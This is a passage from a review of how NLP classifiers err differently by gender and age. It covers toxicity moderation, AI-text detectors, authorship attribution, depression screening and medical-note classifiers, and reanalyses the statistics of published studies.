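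These scores are low partly because Li and colleagues chose the texts so that a classifier that agreed perfectly with adults would miss every toxic one. The results show that moderation based on adult judgements overlooks some of what hurts young people. Because the young people are the readers of these messages, which may come from parents, friends or strangers, the results do not show that classifiers make more mistakes on what young people write.

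False positives may matter more for teenage authors, because a moderator or a model could misclassify friendly teasing as bullying. No study appears to have compared how often classifiers flag harmless posts by teenagers and by adults. Huang and colleagues' English data do not allow this comparison, because their younger group includes everyone from 13 to 29.

### Abuse aimed at older people

HateCheck's definition of hate speech covers age, but none of the seven groups in its sentences is an age group. The eight groups that Hartmann and colleagues compared do not include an age group either. There appears to be no published comparison of how often classifiers miss abuse of older and younger people, or wrongly flag harmless comments about them.

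Researchers have described online abuse of older people. *Korean Online Hate Speech Dataset for Multilabel Classification* (2022) discusses ageism as a form of hate speech and cites research on online attacks against older people for their political views and for supposedly ignoring social norms. *GrandGuard* (2026) sets out a more detailed policy, which prohibits calling older people a drain on society, mocking dementia or incontinence, and expressing disgust at ageing bodies. The policy allows stories with a grumpy old character and neutral discussion of pension costs.

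The policy also prohibits talking to older people as if they were toddlers, with phrases such as "cute little old thing". A classifier that relies on insults or negative words could easily miss this condescension, since each word is harmless on its own and "cute" is usually a compliment.

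## Detectors of AI-written text and authorship attribution

A detector of AI-written text classifies a text as written by a person or a machine, while authorship attribution picks the most likely author from a list of candidates. Studies of detectors have found gender gaps in both directions, most of them small. Two open-source detectors wrongly flag blog posts by people in their forties more often than posts by teenagers, but the best commercial detectors flag so little human writing that large gaps are unlikely. In authorship attribution, gender and age affect which candidate the system wrongly names when the true author is not on the list.

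### A false positive as an accusation

A detector's "positive" result means machine-written, so a false positive can amount to an accusation of cheating. The law firm Steptoe describes a case at Adelphi University in New York, where a professor ran a student's essay through the detection service Turnitin and got a score of 100%. After a hearing, the university recorded a violation and rejected the student's appeal, so he sued. In January 2026 a judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and told the university to expunge his record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).

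Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. Language models tend to write predictably, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. Others, such as Desklib, are language models fine-tuned on examples of human and machine writing. ZipPy measures how well a text compresses together with a sample of AI writing.

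Detectors can mistake human writing for machine text when it is predictable. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes the best-known example, a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors labelled many English essays by Chinese students as machine-written but rarely mislabelled essays by native speakers. Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to the students' simpler vocabulary, though they had only 179 essays. Polished writing can also be predictable. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 56% of formal essays at a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 1%.

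The effect of style also depends on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing lowered the scores of some detectors and raised those of others, and the change was large enough to matter in 7 of 13. Even if men and women differ consistently in style, which group's writing is scored as more machine-like may therefore vary by detector.

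### Sixteen detectors on school essays

Stowe and colleagues tested their 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Boys wrote 21,277 of the essays and girls wrote 20,466. Humans wrote all of them, so every flag was a false positive. The regression included gender, race, English-learner status, family income, essay length and perplexity.

The gender coefficient was significant for nine detectors. Five were more likely to flag girls' essays and four were more likely to flag boys'. Only one of the nine, a version of DeTeCtive trained on a collection called MAGE, also passed the 5% cut-off for explained importance. It flagged girls' essays more often. Gender accounted for 5.5% of the explained importance and English-learner status for 79%. In a separate test on human and machine essays, this detector had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

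Stowe and colleagues conclude from the regression that there is little evidence of gender bias. However, the 5% cut-off compares gender with the other predictors and does not measure the size of the gap. Glimpse, the second most accurate detector (AUC 0.95), had the largest gender coefficient, at 0.338 towards flagging girls. If the regression codes gender as 0 or 1, a girl's essay had about 40% higher odds of a false flag than a comparable boy's. Glimpse still falls below the cut-off because gender made up only 1.1% of the explained importance. Desklib, the most accurate detector (AUC 0.99), had a gender coefficient of almost exactly zero.

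Some of the unadjusted differences had other causes. The detector E5 gave girls' essays higher scores on average, but after adjustment boys' essays scored slightly higher, and the difference was not significant.

The regression also tended to explain the errors of more accurate detectors less well, which Stowe and colleagues take as a sign that these detectors are less biased. The correlation across the 16 detectors was −0.49, and one this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

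### Boys and girls who are learning English

In the same study, Stowe and colleagues divided the students into 16 subgroups by gender, race, English-learner status and income. They report that seven detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-White English learners more often, and that the problem was worse for boys because three of the seven showed a significant difference only for boys. The table gives the difference in error rate between each subgroup's essays and all other essays, in percentage points. A dash means the difference was not significant.

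| Detector | AUC | Boys, not poor | Boys, poor | Girls, not poor | Girls, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 0.95 | – | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | – | −3 | – | – |
| Ghostbuster | 0.67 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 13 |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.48 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| E5 | 0.36 | 6 | 8 | – | – |
| BiScope (Arxiv) | 0.33 | – | 4 | – | – |
| ZipPy | 0.26 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 12 |

These figures hardly support the claim about boys. Three detectors showed a significant difference only for boys. One of them, Binoculars, flagged boys less often than other students. The other two, E5 and BiScope, had AUCs below 0.4, so they usually gave human essays higher scores than machine-written ones. Of the four remaining detectors, three flagged boys and girls at similar rates, and Glimpse flagged girls more often.

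The contrast with White English learners, whom only one detector flagged significantly more often, is also weaker than it looks because they wrote only 1,221 essays, compared with 9,443 by non-White learners. If a detector wrongly flags about 30% of essays, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant in a White subgroup of average size, but only about 4 in a non-White one.

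### Human readers

To compare detectors with people, Stowe and colleagues asked three experts to tell students' essays from imitations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts were right 45% to 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The first was more suspicious of boys' essays, by 6 percentage points, and the other two were more suspicious of girls' essays, by 10 points and 1 point. None of these differences was significant.

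This is weak evidence that people are fairer than detectors. If each expert read about 65 human essays by each gender, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 17 points, which is larger than almost any gap the detectors showed.

Readers who know the genre may do better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.70 for admissions staff at an American master's program. The reference labels came from GPTZero, a commercial detector, so the AUC measures how well the staff agreed with GPTZero.

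### Bloggers from their teens to their forties

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open-source detectors on several collections, including the 2004 blog collection described earlier. They took about 5,000 posts from each of four age bands and had language models rewrite each post.

For human posts, they report that Desklib's recall fell from 0.92 for teenagers to 0.80 for people in their forties, but they do not define which class recall refers to. Their separate results for the rewritten posts settle the question. Let *h* be the share of human posts that a detector recognises as human, and *a* the share of machine-written posts that it recognises as machine-written. With equal numbers of both:

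- precision for "human" = *h* / (*h* + 1 − *a*)

For teenagers, *h* = 0.92 and *a* = 0.49 give 0.92 / 1.43 = 0.64, which is the published precision. The other age bands match to within rounding. Recall is therefore the share of human posts that the detector recognised as human, and the remaining human posts are false positives.

| Age of blogger | Desklib: human posts flagged | Desklib: machine posts missed | E5: human posts flagged | E5: machine posts missed |
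|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 8% | 51% | 45% | 40% |
| Twenties | 12% | 47% | 61% | 23% |
| Thirties | 14% | 40% | 68% | 17% |
| Forties | 20% | 38% | 72% | 14% |

Both detectors labelled text as machine-written more often when the original blogger was older. They wrongly flagged a larger share of older bloggers' own posts, and with samples this large the gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they also caught a larger share of the machine-written versions of those posts. The average of each detector's accuracy on human and machine-written posts therefore hardly changed with age, staying between 70% and 73% for Desklib and at about 57% for E5 in every age band.

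The other two detectors add little evidence because RADAR wrongly flagged 69% to 78% of human posts and ZipPy missed at least 95% of the machine-written ones.

School essays show the opposite pattern. Desklib wrongly flagged 11% of essays by eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14, and 7% of those by twelfth-graders. RADAR wrongly flagged 43% and 27%. Students in different grades may have answered different essay questions, so age may not be the cause. Still, the results give no reason to expect detectors to disadvantage older writers in general.

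Basu and colleagues compared error rates by gender on about 4,000 school essays by girls and about 4,000 by boys, from one of the collections that Stowe and colleagues also used. Desklib wrongly flagged 16% of girls' essays and 15% of boys'. E5 wrongly flagged 83% of girls' essays and 75% of boys'. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but E5's gender difference in scores disappeared after adjustment in the larger study. E5 is also useless as a detector, whatever its gender gap, because it flagged about four in five of these human-written essays.

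Error rates here also depend on the threshold. Basu and colleagues used Desklib's default, while Stowe and colleagues set their own using 1,000 sample texts. The precision and recall that Stowe and colleagues report for a similar set of essays imply a false positive rate of about 2%.

### How low error rates limit a gap

Commercial detectors wrongly flag human writing far less often. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 passages written before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. At a threshold of 0.5, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and Pangram none. An older open-source detector based on RoBERTa flagged 95%.

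A low overall rate limits the gap between groups even if nobody has recorded their gender or age. The gap is largest when every false positive falls on one group. If *r* is the overall false positive rate and *p* is the smaller group's share of the human texts:

- largest possible gap = *r* / *p*

If men and women wrote equal numbers of the texts, GPTZero's overall error rate of 0.7% means that its rates for the two groups differ by at most 1.4 percentage points. Pangram made no errors on 1,992 passages, which suggests that its true error rate is below about 0.15% and that its gender gap is below about 0.3 points. These limits hold only for the kinds of writing in the test, and they are much looser for small groups. If people over 60 wrote 5% of the texts, their error rate could be as high as 14% with an overall rate of 0.7%.

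The test included 200 posts from the blog collection that Basu and colleagues used. With thresholds chosen to suit the data, Pangram and Originality.ai flagged none of them and GPTZero flagged 0.5%. These detectors are therefore unlikely to have an age gap as large as Desklib's 12 points, though people over 40 may have written few of the 200 posts.

Newer versions remain accurate on professional writing. Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

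Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 real applications submitted between 2020 and 2025. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence, so its false positive rates could not have differed much between any large groups in those cycles. In later years it flagged younger applicants more often. This probably reflects greater use of AI by younger people, since the detector had wrongly flagged almost no earlier essays, but nobody knows for certain which of the later essays were written with AI.

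Low error rates in these tests do not guarantee low rates elsewhere. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), Desklib flagged 79.6% of human-written essays in Kazakh. The false positive rate also depends on whether text lightly edited by AI counts as human. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of research abstracts edited this way, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. If a university allows such editing, these flags are false accusations, and whichever group uses AI editing more will face them more often.

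### Naming the author of a comment

In authorship attribution, a program learns several candidates' styles from texts they are known to have written, then assigns a new text to one of them. Moderators can use it to check whether a banned user has returned under another name, and an employer could use it to identify an anonymous critic. A mistake can harm the person wrongly named and may benefit the true author.

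Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, tested whether gender and age affect errors in authorship attribution. They collected comments by Reddit users who displayed their gender or year of birth next to their username. The gender comparison included 2,842 men, 2,991 women and 1,149 people who described themselves as trans. The age comparison was between people born from 1968 to 1972 (Generation X) and people born from 1999 to 2003 (Generation Z). The attribution program learned from about 5,000 words by each candidate author, then assigned newer comments to one of 4, 8 or 16 candidates.

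When the true author was among the candidates, the program identified them roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Wyss and Overdorf found no significant difference by gender or age in how often it misclassified people's comments, and concluded that the method was fair in this setting. They kept that conclusion in the final version, published in May 2026.

The evidence that accuracy doesn't depend on the mix of candidates is better for gender than for age. Wyss and Overdorf also fitted a line showing how accuracy changed with the number of Generation X candidates. With 16 candidates, the line starts at 76% when all are from Generation Z and falls by about one percentage point for each one from Generation X. They call this slope close to zero, but even allowing for rounding, it adds up to a drop of at least 8 points over 16 candidates. The lines for 4 and 8 candidates also fall, by roughly 4 to 9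 points overall. The program may therefore misclassify older people's comments more often, which would make those people slightly harder to identify. The equivalent lines for men and women are flat with 8 and 16 candidates.

### When the true author is not on the list

Wyss and Overdorf then removed the true author from the candidates, so every answer was wrong. This is closer to real investigations, in which the culprit may not be among the suspects. The program now tended to name someone of the same gender as the true author. This tendency was significant with 4, 8 and 16 candidates, though only at the 5% level with 16. The program also tended to name someone of the same generation with 8 and 16 candidates. With 4 candidates, that tendency was significant only for comments by Generation X, and only at the 5% level.

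Suppose a banned woman returns under a new name, and the eight suspects, four women and four men, are all innocent. If the program attributes 60% of her comments to women, each woman is blamed for 15% of them and each man for 10%. These figures are invented, because the published tests show whether the tendency is significant but not how large it is. If most banned users are men, innocent men will receive more of the false accusations instead. Comparing the error rates for men's and women's comments would not reveal this problem, because those rates group errors by who wrote the comment rather than by who was wrongly named.

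Investigators with thousands of candidate authors may use a program to produce a shortlist. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian, 2025) reports 25,000 searches among 111,396 Reddit users. If the rankings were random, each user would appear in the top ten about two or three times. With one model, one user wrongly appeared about 117 times. LUAR, the most accurate of the five models, placed the true author among the first eight in 82% of searches, but it wrongly listed one user almost ten times as often as expected.

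High accuracy limits how much an AI detector's error rates can differ between groups, but it doesn't limit the differences in how often people are wrongly included on a shortlist of possible authors. A list of ten always contains at least nine people who did not write the text, and the same people may appear on it repeatedly. The risk of being wrongly listed was highest for users whose writing was close to the average of all candidates. If one gender or age group writes closer to that average, its members will be suspected more often. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues did not test this, although one of their other datasets, the blog collection, records both gender and age.

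## Depression detection and the classification of medical notes

Depression classifiers use people's own words, from interviews or online posts, so studies of their errors compare groups of authors. Doctors and nurses write medical notes, so studies of classifiers for these notes compare groups of patients instead. In tests on interviews, depression classifiers have usually missed depressed men more often than depressed women, but these tests included only about 20 depressed people of each gender. For medical notes, the best-supported gap is by age. A language model missed nearly half of the older hospital patients who injected drugs, compared with about one in nine of the younger ones.

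### Interviews with 186 people

*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested classifiers on interview transcripts from DAIC-WOZ, a collection that many depression researchers use. The reference label came from the PHQ-8, a depression symptom questionnaire. The comparison by gender covers 85 women, 23 of whom were depressed, and 101 men, 19 of whom were depressed.

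Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that called nobody depressed would be correct for 77% of these people. For comparison, the meta-analysis *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* reports an average accuracy of 80% across studies and 84% for structured interviews.

Junias and colleagues fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa already trained on texts about mental health. The transcripts were too long for the model, so the researchers split them into overlapping 300-word passages, classified each passage and took the majority vote. They also prompted GPT-4o-mini with one, three or five labelled example interviews.

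The published results include sensitivity and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and the share of non-depressed people classified correctly. The false positive rate follows from these two figures:

- false positive rate = 1 + sensitivity − 2 × balanced accuracy

| Classifier | Depressed women missed | Depressed men missed | Other women flagged | Other men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
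| Mental-RoBERTa, ordinary training | 47% | 61% | 8% | 5% |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group training | 18% | 27% | 35% | 32% |
| Mental-RoBERTa, penalty for unequal losses | 19% | 23% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example | 19% | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples and a fairness instruction | 24% | 24% | 22% | 38% |

With ordinary training, Mental-RoBERTa had a sensitivity of 0.53 for women and 0.39 for men, a gap of 14 percentage points. The uncertainty is large because so few participants were depressed:

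- standard error = √(0.53 × 0.47 / 23 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 19) = 0.153
- 95% confidence interval = 0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.153, or about −16 to 44 points

The classifier could therefore miss depressed men far more often than depressed women, or somewhat less often.

GPT-4o-mini with one example had a sensitivity of 0.81 for women and 0.74 for men. Even if the test included all 42 depressed participants, the interval for this 7-point gap runs from about −18 to 32 points. The published precision implies that 23% of the men and 37% of the women in the test were depressed, compared with 19% and 27% of all participants, so the test probably included only some participants, which would make the interval wider. Junias and colleagues conclude that the language model had less gender bias than the fine-tuned one, but the test had too few people to distinguish a 7-point gap from a 14-point one.

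### False alarms that the fairness score leaves out

Junias and colleagues measure fairness with a score they call equalised odds, defined as 1 minus the absolute gap in sensitivity. Equalised odds normally also covers the false positive rate, so their score measures equal opportunity instead.

The omission matters for GPT-4o-mini. With three examples and an instruction to treat everyone equally, it missed 24% of the depressed participants of each gender and received a perfect score of 1.00. Yet it wrongly flagged 38% of the men and 22% of the women who were not depressed. Its false positive rate was higher for men in all nine combinations of instruction and number of examples, by 7 to 16 points. The nine results come from the same interviews, so they are not independent. If the test included everyone, the interval for the 16-point gap would be about 1 to 31 points.

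With one example in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini had higher rates of both misses and false alarms for men than for women. Lowering the threshold for men would reduce misses but increase false alarms, so changing the threshold could not fix both.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the classifier's answers are from the correct labels. Worst-group training instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Junias and colleagues found that worst-group training narrowed Mental-RoBERTa's gap in sensitivity from 14 to 8.5 points, and they judge it the better of the two methods they tried.

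It also made the classifier flag far more people. If the published rates held for all 186 participants, the classifier would find about 13 more depressed people and raise about 39 more false alarms. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, rising from 0.67 to 0.70 for men and from 0.725 to 0.731 for women. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might have had a similar effect, but Junias and colleagues did not test this. In screening, the extra false alarms may be acceptable if a short conversation with a nurse can clear them up.

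The other method adds a penalty when the groups' losses differ. It reduced the gap in sensitivity to 4.5 points, but the classifier then flagged nearly two thirds of the people who were not depressed. Its balanced accuracy was 0.56 for men and 0.59 for women, where guessing would score 0.50.

### A t value of −95

After worst-group training, sensitivity was 0.73 for men and 0.82 for women. The published t value for this difference is −95. A t value is a difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant. But the interval for the difference based on the number of depressed people is about −17 to 34 points, which includes zero.

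The main reason for the contradiction is that the test compares ten training runs per gender, and reruns are not additional people.

The t value is probably also miscalculated. Each run included 19 depressed women, so detecting one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by about 5 points, yet the published spread between runs is only 0.4 points. The spreads for worst-group training look like variances (squared standard deviations). Their square roots are 10 points for men and 6 for women, similar to the spreads for the other training methods. Using these square roots, the t value for sensitivity would be about −2.3.

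With one example, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity did not differ significantly by gender at the usual 5% level under any of the three instructions. The p-values in the table by Junias and colleagues are 0.070 and 0.088 for the first two instructions and 0.377 for the third, which added an appeal to fairness. They make a different mistake here, writing that the difference was significant under the first two and lost significance with the appeal. The gap did shrink, from 7 points with the plainest instruction to 3 with the appeal, but this is weak evidence that the appeal made the model fairer.

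### High accuracy for men, but no depressed men found

In *Underneath the Numbers* (2024), Spitale, Cheong and Gunes describe an earlier test on the same kind of interview. In late 2023 they asked ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5), Bard and LLaMA 2 to rate how depressed each participant was in DAIC-WOZ and an extended version, E-DAIC. They concluded that the models often did better for men. On E-DAIC, for example, ChatGPT with the basic instruction was 78.5% accurate for men and 62.5% accurate for women.

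Their "recall" is identical to accuracy, because it averages over depressed and non-depressed people in proportion to their numbers. It therefore does not show how many depressed people the models found. For ChatGPT on E-DAIC, however, the other published figures fit these counts:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 93 |
| Depressed | 20 | 19 |
| Depressed and flagged | 6 | 0 |
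| Not depressed but flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answers | 25 (62.5%) | 73 (78.5%) |

ChatGPT flagged 7 of 40 women and 1 of 93 men. The ratio of these shares is 16.275, which matches the figure that Spitale and colleagues give for demographic parity.

ChatGPT found 6 of the 20 depressed women and none of the 19 depressed men. Its accuracy was higher for men because it called almost everyone "not depressed", which was true of 80% of the men but only half of the women. If it had been equally likely to find depressed people of either gender, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This is only moderate evidence of a gender difference, because the result comes from one of 18 combinations of model, instruction and dataset. When the instruction stated the participant's gender, ChatGPT found 3 of the depressed women and 1 of the depressed men.

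With the basic instruction, Bard and LLaMA 2 had higher accuracy but lower precision for women on both datasets. All three models are now obsolete. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ, so these results and those of Junias and colleagues may include data from some of the same people.

### Depression on Twitter

Social media provides data on more people, but the labels are less reliable. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) presented *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* as the first study to measure how depression classifiers trained on such data perform for different groups. They used two partly overlapping collections of tweets, one by 950 people and one by 2,800. Half of the people in each had written that they had a diagnosis of depression, and the rest were a comparison group.

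Aguirre and colleagues first checked whether the collections were representative. American surveys found that depression was almost 1.9 times as common in women as in men. If equal numbers of men and women use Twitter, about 65% of depressed users should be women. Both collections had a higher share of women than this, so men were under-represented even after allowing for the difference in depression rates.

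Aguirre and colleagues then trained logistic regression classifiers on word frequencies, word categories and topics. They found that the classifiers performed worse for under-represented groups, and concluded that the composition of the data did not fully explain the difference.

In this study, a program guessed each user's gender from their tweets and was right 83.3% of the time in its own test. If its mistakes were random and equally common for both genders, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.7. Aguirre and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only users for whom the program was more than 95% confident. To check whether the same words were influencing both the gender guess and the depression score, they split each person's tweets into two sets and used one for each purpose. This does not remove the overlap entirely, because a person's habits of expression appear in both sets.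 They also tried guessing gender from names. The depression classifiers performed similarly with all three approaches.

### Suicide risk and age

Studies of suicide risk rarely break down errors by the writer's gender or age, and often they cannot. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), which describes a classifier for Reddit posts, notes that nobody can audit the classifier's performance by demographic group because the data do not include demographic attributes.

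When a dataset doesn't record writers' gender or age, researchers can add these details to the text. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, does this with posts related to suicide. A language model removes clues to the writer's identity from each post. The researchers then create 18 versions with different combinations of gender, ethnicity and age group, and check whether a classifier's answer changes. The wording otherwise stays the same, so the test would not reveal whether a classifier misses older people's distress because they express it differently.

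Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-enriched social determinants of health improve prediction of suicide death*, studied 197,581 US veterans discharged from psychiatric hospitals. Two models predicted suicide from administrative data and from social problems that a program extracted from the veterans' medical notes. The researchers measured sensitivity and precision by gender. However, a gender gap in such a model could come from the administrative data as easily as from the notes. In a similar study, *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, information from notes improved predictions only slightly over diagnosis codes. Most of the veterans were men, so the fairness analysis focused on gender.

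*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* examines age in classifying the severity of depression symptoms in English, Spanish and Dutch. It balances the data by gender, by age group and by combinations of the two, so that a difference in group size isn't mistaken for an effect of age. Junias and colleagues cite this work as evidence that performance varies with age, gender and language, but they don't say which age group has more errors.

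### Drug use in hospital discharge summaries

The clearest age gap in medical text comes from the Sydney hospital study described earlier, in which Goodman-Meza and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 to find patients who injected drugs. Its sensitivity was 0.884 for patients under 52 and 0.536 for older ones, a gap too large to be due to chance. The difference by sex was small and could be due to chance. The model wrongly flagged only one of the 710 patients who did not inject drugs.

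A gap of this size would distort the statistics such a tool is meant to provide. Injecting drug use was about four times as common among the younger patients as among the older ones, but in Llama 3.3's results it appeared nearly seven times as common. A hospital relying on these results would underestimate drug injection among older patients by almost half and might plan too few services for them.

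Past drug use is a plausible explanation. Of the 27 patients the model missed, 17 had injected in the past and 10 were current users, and the notes often mentioned their drug use in subtle or indirect language. Older patients are more likely to have stopped long ago. But Goodman-Meza and colleagues did not report how many of the 13 older patients the model missed were past users. The number could be anywhere from 3 to 13.

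The model may have detected some of the past use that it left out of its main answer. The instruction included a separate question about whether the patient had injected drugs in the past, and the published figures imply that the model missed only 2 of 28 patients on that question. Counting a patient as positive if any answer about injecting is positive might therefore narrow the gap, but it would probably also add false positives, because the model was much less precise on the separate questions.

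The study tested eight models but compared age groups only for Llama 3.3, which had the best average score across all questions. Two others, a medical version of Llama 3 and Mistral, scored higher on identifying injecting drug use. The medical model missed at most about 14 of the 149 patients, roughly half as many as Llama 3.3, and may have a smaller age gap or none.

The reference labels came from one reviewer, who also categorised the errors. A second reviewer might have disagreed about the vaguest notes, which could matter most for older patients if their drug use was mentioned only in passing. Even so, the model improves on the usual method, which relies on diagnosis codes. The best combination of codes found only 32% of all patients who injected drugs, while Llama 3.3 found 54% of the older ones.

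### Diagnoses and symptoms

Other studies of medical notes have found little or no difference. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o* tested whether GPT-4o could detect a blood clot in the lung from a radiologist's summary. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.970 for 98 women and 0.972 for 102 men, but the confidence intervals allow a difference of about 0.05 in either direction.

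The scores ranged from 0.963 to 1 across the age groups under 90 and fell to 0.823 for patients aged 90 and over. The oldest group had only ten patients, so one or two mistakes could explain its lower score, and its interval runs from 0.5 to 1. Radiologists usually state plainly whether they see a clot, which makes the kind of error that Llama 3.3 made on indirect mentions of drug use less likely.

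Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, looked for 14 symptoms in the notes of patients with lasting problems after COVID-19. They compared a rule-based program, BioMedICUS, with two fine-tuned LLaMA models. For symptoms that patients had, all three did slightly better on men's notes:

| System | Recall, men | Recall, women | Precision, men | Precision, women |
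|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedICUS | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Systems that found no cases of a rare symptom still scored about 0.5 on this recall, so it is not the same as sensitivity and appears to average the results for patients with and without each symptom. A gap of 2 or 3 points in this average could come from missed symptoms, false positives or both.

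The differences are also small for a test with only about 150 patients, and Thakkar and colleagues report no intervals for them. Since all three systems processed the same notes, a few difficult notes about women could have lowered all three scores. The Sydney study found the opposite pattern, with its model missing men slightly more often. Neither result is strong enough to suggest that classifiers of medical notes generally favour one sex.

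### Stigmatising language

Some classifiers detect words in medical notes that portray a patient negatively, such as "noncompliant". A false negative leaves a slur or an unfair judgement in the record for the next doctor to read, while a false positive flags a note that contains neither.

*Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) compares fine-tuned and prompted models on 5,043 sentences from a Boston hospital. It reports the gap between men and women for sex, and the largest distance of any of four patient groups from the median for age. The table gives the averages over five models of each type, in percentage points.

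| Models | Sensitivity, by sex | Sensitivity, by age | False positives, by sex | False positives, by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 3.7 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Prompted, no examples | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Prompted, 16 examples per category | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

These figures give the size of each gap but not its direction, so they don't show which patients had more errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompted models are fairer, but the gaps reported for those models look too small to be credible. After training and validation, 1,000 sentences were left for testing, of which about 60 would be stigmatising sentences about patients aged 25 or under. Missing one more of those sentences would lower that group's sensitivity by 1.7 points. Chance alone would typically produce an age gap of about 4 points, yet no prompted model had one above 1.3. Even if the models had classified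 all 5,043 sentences, chance would usually produce a gap of about 2 points. The gap calculation therefore needs checking before anyone relies on the comparison.

The fine-tuned models' average age gap of 7.7 points is larger than chance would typically produce, and RoBERTa's gap reached 10.8 points. Without the direction of each gap, it is impossible to tell whether the five models disadvantaged the same age group.

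Xue and colleagues compared notes from the same hospital about transgender, non-binary and other gender-expansive patients with notes about the remaining patients. They counted misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he", as stigmatising. By their labels, 62% of the notes about gender-expansive patients contained stigmatising language, compared with 26% of the other notes.

The test set had 151 notes. BERT wrongly flagged as stigmatising 14 of 27 harmless notes about gender-expansive patients (52%) but only 5 of 59 harmless notes about other patients (8%). The interval for this gap is about 23 to 64 percentage points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. BERT also missed a smaller share of the stigmatising notes about gender-expansive patients (18%) than of those about other patients (35%), which suggests that it flagged notes about gender-expansive patients more readily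 whether or not the language was stigmatising.

The most accurate classifier was a version of Longformer, a model designed for long documents, which Xue and colleagues had trained in several stages. It missed 22% of the stigmatising notes about gender-expansive patients, compared with 15% of those about other patients. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless notes about gender-expansive patients, compared with 10% of those about others. There were so few notes that neither gap is statistically significant. When the researchers no longer counted misgendering as stigmatising, the gap in false positive rates fell from 16 percentage points to 4.

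Xue and colleagues also tried giving each group its own threshold, chosen on the training notes. This reduced the 16-point gap to 7 points and nearly eliminated the gap in sensitivity, and correct answers rose from 125 to 126. The published rates imply that wrong flags fell from 7 to 5 for gender-expansive patients and rose from 6 to 7 for the others. These changes involve only three wrong flags, too few to show that the thresholds would work as well on new notes. To apply the thresholds, a hospital would also have to know which patients are gender-expansive, and its records often lack that information.

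## Causes in the training texts and their labels

A trained classifier learns from texts that some people wrote and, usually, other people labelled. Either step can produce a gap in error rates. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, distinguish four origins of such gaps:

- **Selection bias**: the people who wrote the training texts differ from the people whose texts the classifier will process.
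- **Label bias**: the labels on the training texts are wrong in a way that depends on the group.
- **Overamplification**: the model exaggerates a small, real difference between groups.
- **Semantic bias**: the model's representations of words carry unwanted associations, such as one between doctors and men.

Researchers can test for selection bias and label bias by changing the data. If error rates differ because the data has too few texts from one group, adding more should close the gap. Using the writers' own labels should close a gap caused by annotators' mistakes. Customer reviews can provide enough texts by both men and women, along with the reviewers' own labels, but sentiment classifiers trained on them still make more errors on men's reviews.

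Selection bias depends on how a classifier is used as well as on its training data. A classifier trained on teenagers' blogs has selection bias when a company applies it to pensioners' emails, but not when the company applies it to other teenagers' blogs.

### How a shortage of texts produces errors

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss over all the training texts. If men wrote a share *p* of them:

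- average loss = *p* × average loss on men's texts + (1 − *p*) × average loss on women's texts

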